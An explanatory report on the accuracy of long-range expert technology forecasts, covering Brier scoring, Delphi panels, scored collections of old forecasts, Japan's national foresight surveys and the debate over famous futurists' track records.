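# How accurately experts forecast technology ten years ahead, and whether fundamental advances can be foreseen

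## What does a ten-year technology forecast claim, and how can it be scored?

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines, materials and techniques will become available, when they will arrive, how well they will work and how fast their use will spread. Governments rely on it to plan defence and research, and companies use it to decide which products to develop. The practice is more than a century old, but the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces its modern form to 1945. That year, a committee led by the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote *Toward New Horizons*, a survey of wartime technology and future research for the US Army Air Forces. RAND, a research organisation that began by advising the Air Force, developed further methods over the next two decades.

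A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. A forecast is long-range if its horizon is ten years or more.

### Three kinds of claim

A trend forecast claims that a measured quantity, such as a cost or a speed, will reach a given value by a given date. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1977 forecast that the average car in the US would run 27 to 29 miles on a gallon of fuel in 2000. Forecasters usually reach such figures by extending past measurements, as people do with Moore's law, the observation that computer processing power improves at a steady rate. The method works as long as the forces behind the trend persist.

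A milestone forecast claims that by a given date, somebody will reach a goal that people can already describe. Landing a person on the Moon was such a goal long before anyone could build the rocket. The car was another, and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought it was easy to foresee because everyone could picture a carriage without a horse, according to The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*.

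A fundamental advance is a discovery or method that changes what a field can do or how it works, and that was not part of the field's plans beforehand. X-rays are an example. Wilhelm Röntgen came upon them in 1895 while experimenting with cathode-ray tubes. Ten years earlier, physicists had no project to find a ray that photographs bones, so they had no reason to forecast when one would be found.

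Forecasts of trends, milestones and fundamental advances differ in how much the forecaster already knows. For a trend, the forecaster knows the quantity and its past values. For a milestone, the forecaster has a description that lacks only a date, while for a fundamental advance there is no description yet.

### Ways of asking experts

The simplest method is to ask one expert for an opinion. Forecasters sometimes call this a "genius forecast", and it reflects that person's biases. In a survey, many experts answer the same questions separately, and the organisers report the spread of answers. A committee of appointed experts, such as von Kármán's, discusses the field and agrees on a single report. The National Research Council warns that a forceful member can sway such a group, and that members may conform to the prevailing view without examining it.

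RAND devised the Delphi panel to avoid those pressures. Panel members answer anonymously in several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers and reasons. A forecasting tournament compares individuals, teams or methods on the same questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts on an event, and the price is taken as the event's probability.

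For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, an early Delphi study, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. They formed six panels and sent each panel four questionnaires, roughly two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by naming inventions, which Gordon and Helmer cut to 49 items. Each member then spread probabilities for every item over a series of time periods, and Gordon and Helmer used these to calculate the year by which that member gave the item an even chance. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988. For widely accepted drugs that change personality, the median moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 over successive rounds. Gordon and Helmer could not say how much of that movement came from the exchange of views, because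 they had also sharpened the wording and the panel's membership had changed, and members can in any case converge on a wrong date.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

The National Research Council argues that a forecast is worth having if it leads to a better decision, so accuracy is not the only test. That is fair, but a planner deciding how far to trust a forecast still needs to know how often similar ones came true.

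The usual measure for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the score, added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large.

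In this invented example, a battery engineer gives probabilities for five statements about the world in ten years. The engineer's forecasts are compared with a baseline, which is a simple rule that a forecaster should be able to beat. The rule here is that current trends continue and nothing new arrives, so it gives 80% to the statement that the price will fall and 20% to each of the other four.

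| Statement about year ten | Engineer | Happened? | Squared gap | Baseline | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery packs cost less than half today's price | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| A car with a solid-state battery is on sale | 70% | No | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Recycled lithium meets a tenth of demand | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Sodium batteries outsell lithium ones | 30% | No | 0.09 | 20% | 0.04 |
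| An airline flies passengers on battery power | 10% | No | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.152 | | 0.160 |

The engineer could not have expected a better score by exaggerating their confidence. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score, 0.30, by claiming to be certain it will happen.

Whether 0.152 is a good score depends on the comparison. The engineer looks skilled against a constant forecast of 50%, but beats the rule of continuing trends by 0.008. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a minimal baseline in which an uninformed judge gives every possible answer the same probability. That baseline is very easy to beat on many technology questions.

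Easy questions can make a forecaster look better than they are, even more than a weak baseline does. Muehlhauser's example of an easy forecast is that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. If the engineer adds five statements such as "shops will still sell batteries", gives each 99%, and is right every time, the Brier score falls from 0.152 to 0.076, although the engineer knows no more about batteries than before. A baseline that assumes no change would also give the added statements 99%, because shops sell batteries today, and its score would fall from 0.160 to 0.080. The engineer's score would therefore still be only 5% lower than the baseline's, as it was before the easy statements were added.

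Tournament organisers can correct for difficulty because many people answer each question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, a 2026 analysis of forecasting tournaments, subtracts the score of the crowd's median forecast on the same question from each forecast's score. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, used a Brier score adjusted for each question's estimated difficulty until March 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Old forecasts seldom allow either correction, because nobody else answered the same questions at the time. The mathematician Niall MacKay argues in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) that even tournament scores can't be compared fairly when the tournaments cover different sets of events.

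Average scores also understate skill at forecasting rare events. If events of some kind happen a share *b* of the time, a forecaster who knows only that share can expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*). This is 0.25 for even-odds events and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance, so even perfect foresight of the rare events can improve the score by only 0.0475 a question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with equal numbers of each kind. A forecaster with perfect foresight of the rare events and no insight into the others averages about 0.125. One with no insight into the rare events but moderate skill on the even-odds ones averages about 0.10 and so appears to be better. Scoring the rare events separately therefore gives a better measure of skill at foreseeing unlikely breakthroughs.

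Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. The engineer's five forecasts are too few to check this because each probability appears only once. Brier's set of 85 rain forecasts is large enough, and it rained about half the time when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* imagines one who gives each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of the 100 does, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help predict who will win.

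Luck also affects scores. MacKay shows that a forecaster whose probabilities are all ten points off has about a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. By his formula, luck could change the gap between the engineer's score and the baseline's on five questions by as much as 0.13 (one standard deviation), about sixteen times the actual lead. These figures assume that the questions are independent. Questions about one field often depend on the same few events, and a hundred such questions carry less information than a hundred independent ones.

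### What old forecasts lack

Muehlhauser looked for published evaluations of how accurate long-range forecasts had been, commissioned a new one, and concluded that he could learn little of value from any of them. Most of his reasons concern things the original forecasters failed to write down.

Some forecasts are precise enough to check. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) included a calculation by the meteorologist Lester Machta that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Annual averages from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, published by the US oceanic and atmospheric agency (NOAA, 2024), were 369.7 in 2000 and did not reach 380 until 2005. The forecast correctly predicted a rise but overstated it by about a quarter. It can also be compared with a simple baseline, the current increase of about 1.5 parts per million a year given in the caption to the forecast.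 Adding that amount every year to the 1971 average gives 369.8 for 2000, which is much closer to the measured value than the model's forecast. By 2023, however, the same straight line is 17 parts per million too low.

Gordon and Helmer's breakthroughs panel forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in operation, most probably at some point between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser asks what "wide access" means. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether the phrase requires thousands, millions or billions of users. Careful wording was possible even then. For example, Gordon and Helmer's automation panel considered a machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests, and specified that it must respond to questions printed in English.

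Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to score without a reliable record of the outcome. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The evaluators Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the actual figure, but the sources differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, or used words like "likely" and "possibly", which different readers take to mean very different things. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time has done poorly if he was 90% sure of each, but respectably if he was 50% sure. Gordon and Helmer did collect probabilities, but a median date of 1975 means only an even chance of arrival by then, so an arrival in 1985 would not by itself show that the panel was wrong. Scoring the panel requires checking whether about half of many items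 arrived by their median dates.

Forecasts often lack a baseline as well. Scorers can sometimes construct one afterwards for a trend, as with carbon dioxide. This is much harder for a milestone, because "no change" just means that the event never happens, and few people polled a comparison group at the time.

Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, no one who wrote or funded even the most prominent studies ever went back to check the results. When one exercise did better than another, the cause is usually unclear. A Delphi panel may outperform a committee because of its method, easier questions or better-informed members. To separate these causes, an organiser would have to assign forecasters to methods at random, give them all the same questions, and wait ten years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments avoid many of these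 faults, but the results he published in 2005 included only a few forecasts with horizons as long as ten years. Researchers have still scored several large collections of older forecasts, though Muehlhauser found many of the same weaknesses in them.

### Advances that nobody described

Better record-keeping would solve most of these problems for trends and milestones, but not for fundamental advances, because if nobody described an advance, there is no forecast to mark wrong. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their own study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs". They tried to partly overcome this limit by asking the panel for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, on the theory that necessity is the mother of invention. The panel mostly named milestones, such as cheap desalination and controlled fusion power.

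If a panel names 20 developments and 15 of them arrive on time, its success rate is 75%, even if the same decade also brought ten fundamental advances that the panel hadn't thought of. Clarke expected such omissions to matter a great deal, since inventions soon to be made could affect society more than any prophet imagined.

To detect the omissions, a researcher has to list the advances that proved important, without consulting the forecasts, and then search the earlier forecasts for them. The researcher must also judge how closely a forecast has to describe an advance to count. A generous reader could credit the 1964 data store as foresight of the World Wide Web, but a strict one would not. Ordinary scoring can also penalise the experts who came closest. An expert who gave a 3% chance to a breakthrough that later happened receives a Brier score of 0.94 on that question, close to the worst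 possible, while colleagues who never thought of it receive no score.

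## How often have long-range technology forecasts come true?

Researchers have scored several large collections of old technology forecasts and report success rates of 14% to 76% for long-range forecasts. The rates vary partly because some forecasters were better than others, but also because the researchers used different tests of success, and the same forecast can be judged correct under one test and wrong under another.

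### What counts as coming true

The best-known collection of long-range technology forecasts is a list of 100 innovations in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US research organisation. Kahn and Wiener called them "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds each rated every forecast from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant that the event might still happen, and a 4 or 5 meant that the forecast was wrong or baffling.

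Albright counted a forecast as accurate if experts' ratings of it averaged 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to home receivers got some of the best ratings, while human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives got some of the worst. The experts differed greatly over how many of the innovations had happened at all, and disagreed most about loosely worded items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

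For a more objective test, Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and a war novel. Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army assessed the statements in their own fields, with at least four assessing each statement. A statement received the full mark of 1 if, by 2020, someone, anywhere in the world, had built the system and either qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it to use, even experimentally. Partly correct statements received a fraction. Kott and Perconti did not require proof in combat, because that depends on whether there is a war. The average mark was 0.76, but they published it two years before the forecasts fell due.

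In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. The study grew out of a US Defense Department project covering 300 forecasts. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years met this test, but only 14% of those with longer horizons did. Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the study, expanded the work for the Defense Department in 2012 and found that forecasts made from quantitative data were the most accurate.

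*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), the evaluation Muehlhauser commissioned for Open Philanthropy, applied the same 30% allowance to forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, one of which contained no original forecasts. Mullins's team found 761 usable forecasts in the other 16 and determined the outcomes of 435, of which 152 (35%) succeeded. Only 128 of the 435 concerned technology, and 37% of those succeeded. The rest were about matters such as population, the economy and energy.

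These results are not directly comparable. Kott and Perconti call their 0.76 far higher than the 14% from Fye and colleagues. But Kott and Perconti's assessors accepted a technology that arrived at any time up to 2020, whereas Fye and colleagues rejected events that came too early or too late. The 0.76 is also an average mark, not the share of forecasts that succeeded. That share is 81% if success means a mark of at least 0.5, and 73% if it means a mark above 0.5. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to a promising line of research, whether or not anyone had finished the system.

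The researchers also treated hedged forecasts in opposite ways. Mullins left out statements that something "may" or "could" happen, because they don't commit the forecaster to anything. Kott and Perconti reworded them as firm predictions, so they scored a statement that a technology might be available by 2020, given enough progress, as a claim that it would be. The TechCast project used a different test. Its experts forecast the year in which 30% of potential users in industrialised countries would have adopted a technology, which depends on prices and tastes as well as engineering.

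### One forecast, two verdicts

Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study forecast that ion engines, which drive a spacecraft by expelling charged atoms, would become available in 1984. Because the forecast looked 20 years ahead, Mullins allowed an error of six years either way, from 1978 to 1990. The Soviet Union was already using such engines in 1972 to keep satellites in position. Mullins's team recorded the forecast as "fully realized" but counted it as a failure because the engines arrived 12 years early. Under Kott and Perconti's rules, it would have earned full marks because a working system existed before the target date.

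The verdict can also change in the other direction. The same 1964 study predicted that laboratories would create primitive artificial life by 2000. With a 36-year horizon, the allowance is almost 11 years, so anything from 1989 to 2010 counts. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a self-replicating cell with synthetic DNA, and Mullins's team scored the forecast as a success, although they noted that it was not realised at all in 2000. Under Kott and Perconti's rules, it would score zero because nobody had made such a cell by 2000.

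Which test is better depends on how the forecast will be used. A space agency deciding when to design a satellite around ion engines needs the date to be roughly right, and a 12-year error would be costly. An army that wants to know which weapons it might face by 2020 loses less if some appear in 2010, provided it keeps watching for them.

### Easy forecasts and bold ones

Even when forecasts are scored the same way, success rates depend heavily on what the forecasters chose to predict. One of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements, from a book published in 2000, is that computers will be widely used on the battlefield. Kahn and Wiener forecast in 1967 that 58% of the world's people would live in Asia in 2000. Since Asia's share was already 57–58%, Mullins's team read this as a claim that most people would still live in Asia and scored it as a success. They also counted the forecast that US life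 expectancy would "increase somewhat" as a success.

Other forecasters made much riskier predictions. The expert panels in Gordon and Helmer's study predicted that people would fly past Venus by 1984 and land on Mars by 2000. About one in six of their forecasts succeeded, compared with 19 of 28 in *Outlook for Space*, a NASA report from the 1970s that extrapolated from measurements. In Mullins's comparison of methods, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's study, and its panels may have done badly either because opinion is a poor method or because they tried to predict harder things.

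Mullins provides a baseline, which is rare in this literature: a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time under assumptions about how widely dates can vary. The forecasts as a whole did clearly better. Mullins also concludes that each of the seven forecasting methods beat guessing, but the test doesn't support this, because it assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence against that. The expert forecasts did worse than guessing, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

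Beating a random guess is also weak evidence of skill. Kahn and Wiener's list lacks even that baseline, as Muehlhauser points out, but their confidence can still be checked. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation had a "great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser says a "great likelihood" could mean something like 65–90%, but he thinks they more likely expected 90–95% of the list to come true. One reason is that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and seem to have given some of those a chance as high as 83%.

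Either way, the forecasters were overconfident. With 45% of the forecasts accurate, assigning each a 90% probability would give a Brier score of 0.45, and assigning each 65% would give 0.29. Both are worse than the 0.25 from assigning each 50%.

Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the judges and the test stay the same. Within each of three studies, forecasts about computing and related technologies were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials and aerospace. Kott and Perconti's assessors gave an average score of 0.87 to 38 statements about sensing, communication and other information technologies, and 0.65 to 43 statements about weapons, vehicles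 and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Albright suspects that forecasts about computers and communication did better because the cost and power of computers followed steady trends.

That pattern is more trustworthy than any of the overall percentages because it holds for forecasts from both the 1960s and the 1990s, and under different tests. Not everything about computing has been predictable, though. Gordon and Helmer's study forecast that automatic translation would be improving worldwide communication by 1984, but Mullins's team dated its arrival to 2009, when Google Translate covered more than 40 languages.

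### Does accuracy fall with distance?

The evidence is mixed on whether forecasts become less reliable as they look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found that the success rate fell steeply after ten years, from 38–39% to 14%. Mullins found no drop between ten years and more than 20. The two studies used the same 30% allowance, and Mullins worked on both, so different definitions of success can't explain the disagreement.

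One likely reason is the choice of documents. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts that looked more than 20 years ahead as outliers, but most of the forecasts in Mullins's sample look that far ahead. Open Philanthropy also selected Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour. Two NASA reports supplied 65 of the 435 forecasts, and 34 of those 65 succeeded. If all 65 belong among the 128 technology forecasts, as their subjects suggest, then only 13 of the other 63 (21%) succeeded, which is much closer to the 14% that Fye and colleagues found. NASA's forecasters often described technologies that their own agency was working on, so they knew things that few outsiders did.

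The 30% allowance also makes distant forecasts easier to get right. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven years, including the target year, while a 30-year forecast has a window of 19. Mullins's appendix gives the chance that a random guess would succeed at each horizon, assuming the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. The table compares those chances with the results.

| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Random guess would succeed |
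|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

At ten years, the forecasters did almost three times as well as the guess. Beyond 20 years, they did somewhere between equally well and about one and a half times as well. The guess is crude, since it assumes that the event will happen eventually, and Mullins used the forecaster's own range of dates when there was one. Even so, much of the level success rate could come from the wider target, so it does not show that people knew as much about the distant future as about the next decade.

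Mullins's sample also can't show whether accuracy falls between, say, three years and ten, because it contains no short-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti gave high scores to forecasts looking 20 years or more ahead, but their results can't show whether accuracy falls with time either. They had no short-range military forecasts for comparison, and they counted a forecast as correct if the technology arrived early.

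### Were the dates too early or too late?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long horizons. These scored collections seem to contradict the common impression that futurists correctly foresee what will become possible but expect it too soon. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online essay based on wide reading of old predictions, takes roughly that view. When the forecasts came from models, scenarios or trends, the average error was within about a year and a half of zero, but only because early and late dates cancelled out. Individual dates were typically off by five to seven years.

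By contrast, when developments forecast by expert panels did happen, they came an average of six years earlier than predicted.

However, a forecast's timing error can be calculated only if the event has happened. Mullins set aside 12 extreme cases before calculating the errors, which left 423 forecasts. In 236 of these, the event had occurred by the time of the check, mostly between 2016 and 2018. The other 187 are missing from the average. They include a crewed landing on Mars, which was due in 2000 and is now decades late. Some of the missing forecasts were wrong about direction as well as timing, such as one that Canada's natural gas production would fall to less than a million barrels of oil equivalent a day, when it actually grew. But many of the others were too optimistic, and leaving them out hides a tendency to expect things too soon.

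The omission matters most for Gordon and Helmer's panels. Mullins's team could find the date an event occurred for only 22 of the 61 expert forecasts, including three of the extreme cases. The panels were too cautious about many of the events that happened and far too hopeful about the rest. Fye and colleagues had concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and that quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In Mullins's later sample, expert forecasts had the lowest share of events that occurred. That result depends almost entirely on one study from 1964, so it casts doubt on the earlier conclusion but does not refute it.

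### The dispute over famous futurists

In 2022, two writers disagreed about the record of well-known individual forecasters, and much of their disagreement was again about how to score predictions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked whether past forecasts of big technological changes had been so poor that people should ignore present ones, including forecasts of very powerful AI. He asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research firm Arb to check the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

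Karnofsky chose these writers because they had thought seriously about technology and were clearly not famous just for having been right. Choosing people celebrated for their foresight would have filled the list with lucky guessers. Arb spent about eight weeks collecting and grading the predictions. Karnofsky concluded that the three had done about as well as one would expect of a reasonably thoughtful person trying something. He also drew on older assessments of Kahn and Wiener and of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose record he placed between "mediocre" and "fine".

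Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict later that year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Many were too vague to grade. Of the rest, he judged 7% of Kurzweil's to be correct, 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10% of the business writer Patrick Dixon's. For Kurzweil, he graded the list cited by an admiring article, which had credited Kurzweil with 86% by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct".

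Luu argues that Karnofsky was similarly generous in scoring Kurzweil. The assessments covered Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 and 2019, and sorted them into true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false and false. Karnofsky counted the weakly true predictions as true. Luu argues that a weakly true prediction is false as written, and that futurists build their reputations on having such predictions counted as true.

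The effect of leniency is clearest where Luu graded the same predictions both strictly and leniently. In 2004, the programmer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu gives him 50% if the predictions have to be right as written, and between seven and eight out of nine, or over 80%, if they only have to be right about the direction of change.

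Luu's case also has weaknesses. He graded the predictions alone and read only part of Kaku's book. He picked Yegge and other successful forecasters from memory, which he acknowledges may have biased the comparison. Kurzweil is the only futurist both he and Karnofsky discuss in detail, so the low scores for Kaku and Dixon don't show that Arb misjudged Asimov or Clarke.

The percentages also don't reflect how bold the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, but mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. As Luu says, someone who follows Caplan's approach will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Someone whose predictions of surprising developments come true one time in ten might be more useful than Caplan to an investor who can afford nine failures. Neither Luu nor Karnofsky had odds from when the predictions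 were made, so it is hard to defend calling the track record either "fine" or "bad".

Luu's individual examples are more informative than his totals. In 1998 Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper and concluded that households would have a great many by 2005, but the lower prices did not lead people to install more lines. Kurzweil expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year every year by 2011. He based this on the claim that it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu found that the actual figure was about 0.2 years in the US and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil had the trend itself wrong, and could have found that out from published statistics.

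### How many of the forecasts were fundamental advances?

None of these researchers recorded which forecasts concerned fundamental advances, but the number is probably close to zero, because people can seldom describe such an advance beforehand. Kott and Perconti print all 81 of their statements, and each describes a system that engineers in the 1990s could already specify, such as a pilotless scout aircraft or a radar that works through foliage. More than two-thirds of Mullins's forecasts were not about technology, and about half of the rest came from the two NASA reports, which mostly extended existing lines of work.

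The nearest candidates are goals that required a discovery not yet made. One is Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation, which Albright's experts rated among the worst on the list. Gordon and Helmer's study includes at least three for 2000: artificial life, general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases, and the repair of hereditary defects by molecular engineering. Mullins's team counted the artificial life forecast as correct because the time window was wide. They found no vaccine that protects against all or most infections, though they acknowledged that the forecast might have meant something more modest.

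The scores leave out advances that nobody foresaw. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study and others like it, because a country that fails to anticipate an important weapon may suffer as much as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, for example, forecast the repair of hereditary defects. Mullins's team marked that forecast as a failure because doctors had no approved treatment in 2018, but noted that researchers were working on one with CRISPR, a method of editing genes. The discovery of CRISPR brought the goal within reach, but it was not among the forecasts that the team had to score.

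## How well have expert committees and panels foreseen the next decade of a field?

Expert panels and committees have predicted many of the capabilities their fields later developed, such as online shopping and supersonic flight. They have been less accurate about when these would arrive, and have seldom predicted the discoveries and methods that mattered most.

### RAND's panels and the world of 1984

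Mullins's team found that only about one in six forecasts from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 Delphi study came true on time. The study's procedure affected which forecasts appeared, as well as their dates. After the panel on scientific breakthroughs had dated its 49 inventions, Gordon and Helmer judged that the members roughly agreed about ten. They announced those dates and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to object. From the other 39, they picked 17 that they thought worth pursuing and asked members who had given unusual dates to explain them. They left the remaining 22 out of that round. On the weapons panel, 26 of the 58 suggestions were dropped because most members thought them unworkable or of little use.

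Dropping ideas in this way could easily remove a fundamental advance, since an idea that will change a field may look doubtful to most people in it. Even so, the panels' published list included ideas as bold as control of gravity and communication by telepathy.

The space specialists agreed closely about the next 15 years. Gordon and Helmer thought this was because the specialists expected their programme to keep to a firm timetable. Astronauts did land on the Moon in 1969, but the panel also expected a permanent lunar base by 1984, and the US government stopped paying for Moon landings in the early 1970s. Most of the specialists had no special knowledge of whether politicians would keep funding the programme. On the weapons panel, some members knew about secret projects but could not mention them, while others were guessing about work already in progress.

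The study's forecast for 1984 includes automated libraries, translation machines, teaching machines and computers that help managers make decisions. It does not include personal computers, although Intel sold the first microprocessor in 1971 and personal computers were common by 1984. In biology, the breakthroughs panel forecast the repair of hereditary defects, a distant use of genetic engineering, but no item on its list resembles the technique for cutting and joining DNA that created the field. Biologists developed that technique in the early 1970s, and it gave doctors insulin made by bacteria in 1982.

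### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest record of checking its own forecasts. Since 1971 it has run a Delphi survey about every five years, asking experts when hundreds of developments will happen over the next 30 years. Respondents answer in two rounds. For the ninth survey, twelve expert panels also checked the topics of the first five. They judged that about 70% had come true at least in part, according to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*

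The Institute for Future Engineering later repeated the exercise and got almost the same result. Its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and put the share at about 70%, even though 147 of the topics had already failed an earlier check.

Most of these successes were partial. The table combines Yokoo's topic counts with results from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), for checks made 17 or 18 years after each survey. The last column gives the share of topics that the experts had expected relatively soon.

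| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Expected soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

Across all five surveys, about 18% of the topics had fully come true by then and 53% had partly come true.

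The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, but the experts did not necessarily get worse at forecasting. They expected very few of the 1992 topics to be realised soon, so a check after 17 years came early for many of them. Topics in later surveys were also more often about how widely a technology would spread, which is hard to judge, and such topics tend to be rated "partly realised". The mix of topics can't explain the whole decline, because the 1977 survey had the most topics expected soon, yet a smaller share of its topics was fully realised than in the 1971 survey.

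A forecast could also be rated "partly realised" when very little of it had come true. In 2009 the assessors gave that rating to forecasts that scientists would explain the neural basis of human emotion and that AI would imitate the brain's thought processes. They also gave it to a forecast that human efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat budget, although carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was rising every year. They did not compare forecast dates with actual ones, because it was often hard to tell in which year something had come true. The 70% therefore reflects a much easier test than Mullins's.

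Yokoo found that success rates differed widely between fields. They were high in medicine, life science and the environment if partial successes are counted. Information and communication technology had a high rate of full success, which fits the better record of computing forecasts in other studies. Rates were low in transport and energy. Topics the experts considered important, or expected to happen early, came true more often.

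The experts' mistakes about timing also varied by field. In the 1992 survey, they expected 46 of the life-science topics to come true after 2010, but 29 of those had done so at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came true early. Yokoo suspects that experts in the life sciences had come to assume that anything difficult must take a long time.

Even so, the expected dates for some medical goals kept moving later. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop cancers from spreading by 1993. In 1992 they expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel. In the ninth survey they expected a drug for this to be in general clinical use by 2032. Respondents had clearly identified the goal, but each new group thought it was about as many years away as the previous group had.

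### What the Japanese surveys left out

Each of the first five surveys included services that people now use over the Internet. In 1971 the experts foresaw a worldwide reservation network for transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1987 they expected people across Japan to trade second-hand goods through a network by 1994. None of the topics mentioned the Internet. In 1992 the experts expected an international ISDN network, a digital version of the telephone system, to connect almost every country by 2004, but the Internet made that network unnecessary.

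The assessors attributed around 30% of the unrealised topics from the 1987 and 1992 surveys to the arrival of an alternative technology. These failures point to advances that the forecasters missed, and they were most common in communications and electronics. For example, the experts foresaw demand for digital books and car navigation, but they expected the books to use optical memory cards and the navigation device to use optical fibre, and other technologies took their place.

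Their forecasts for cloning were worse. In 1971 they expected a method of producing genetically identical laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. Shortly before February 1997, respondents to the sixth survey gave 2015 as the date for cloning livestock from such cells. That February, Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Dolly was born in July 1996, so researchers had probably reached the goal before the experts placed it almost 20 years away.

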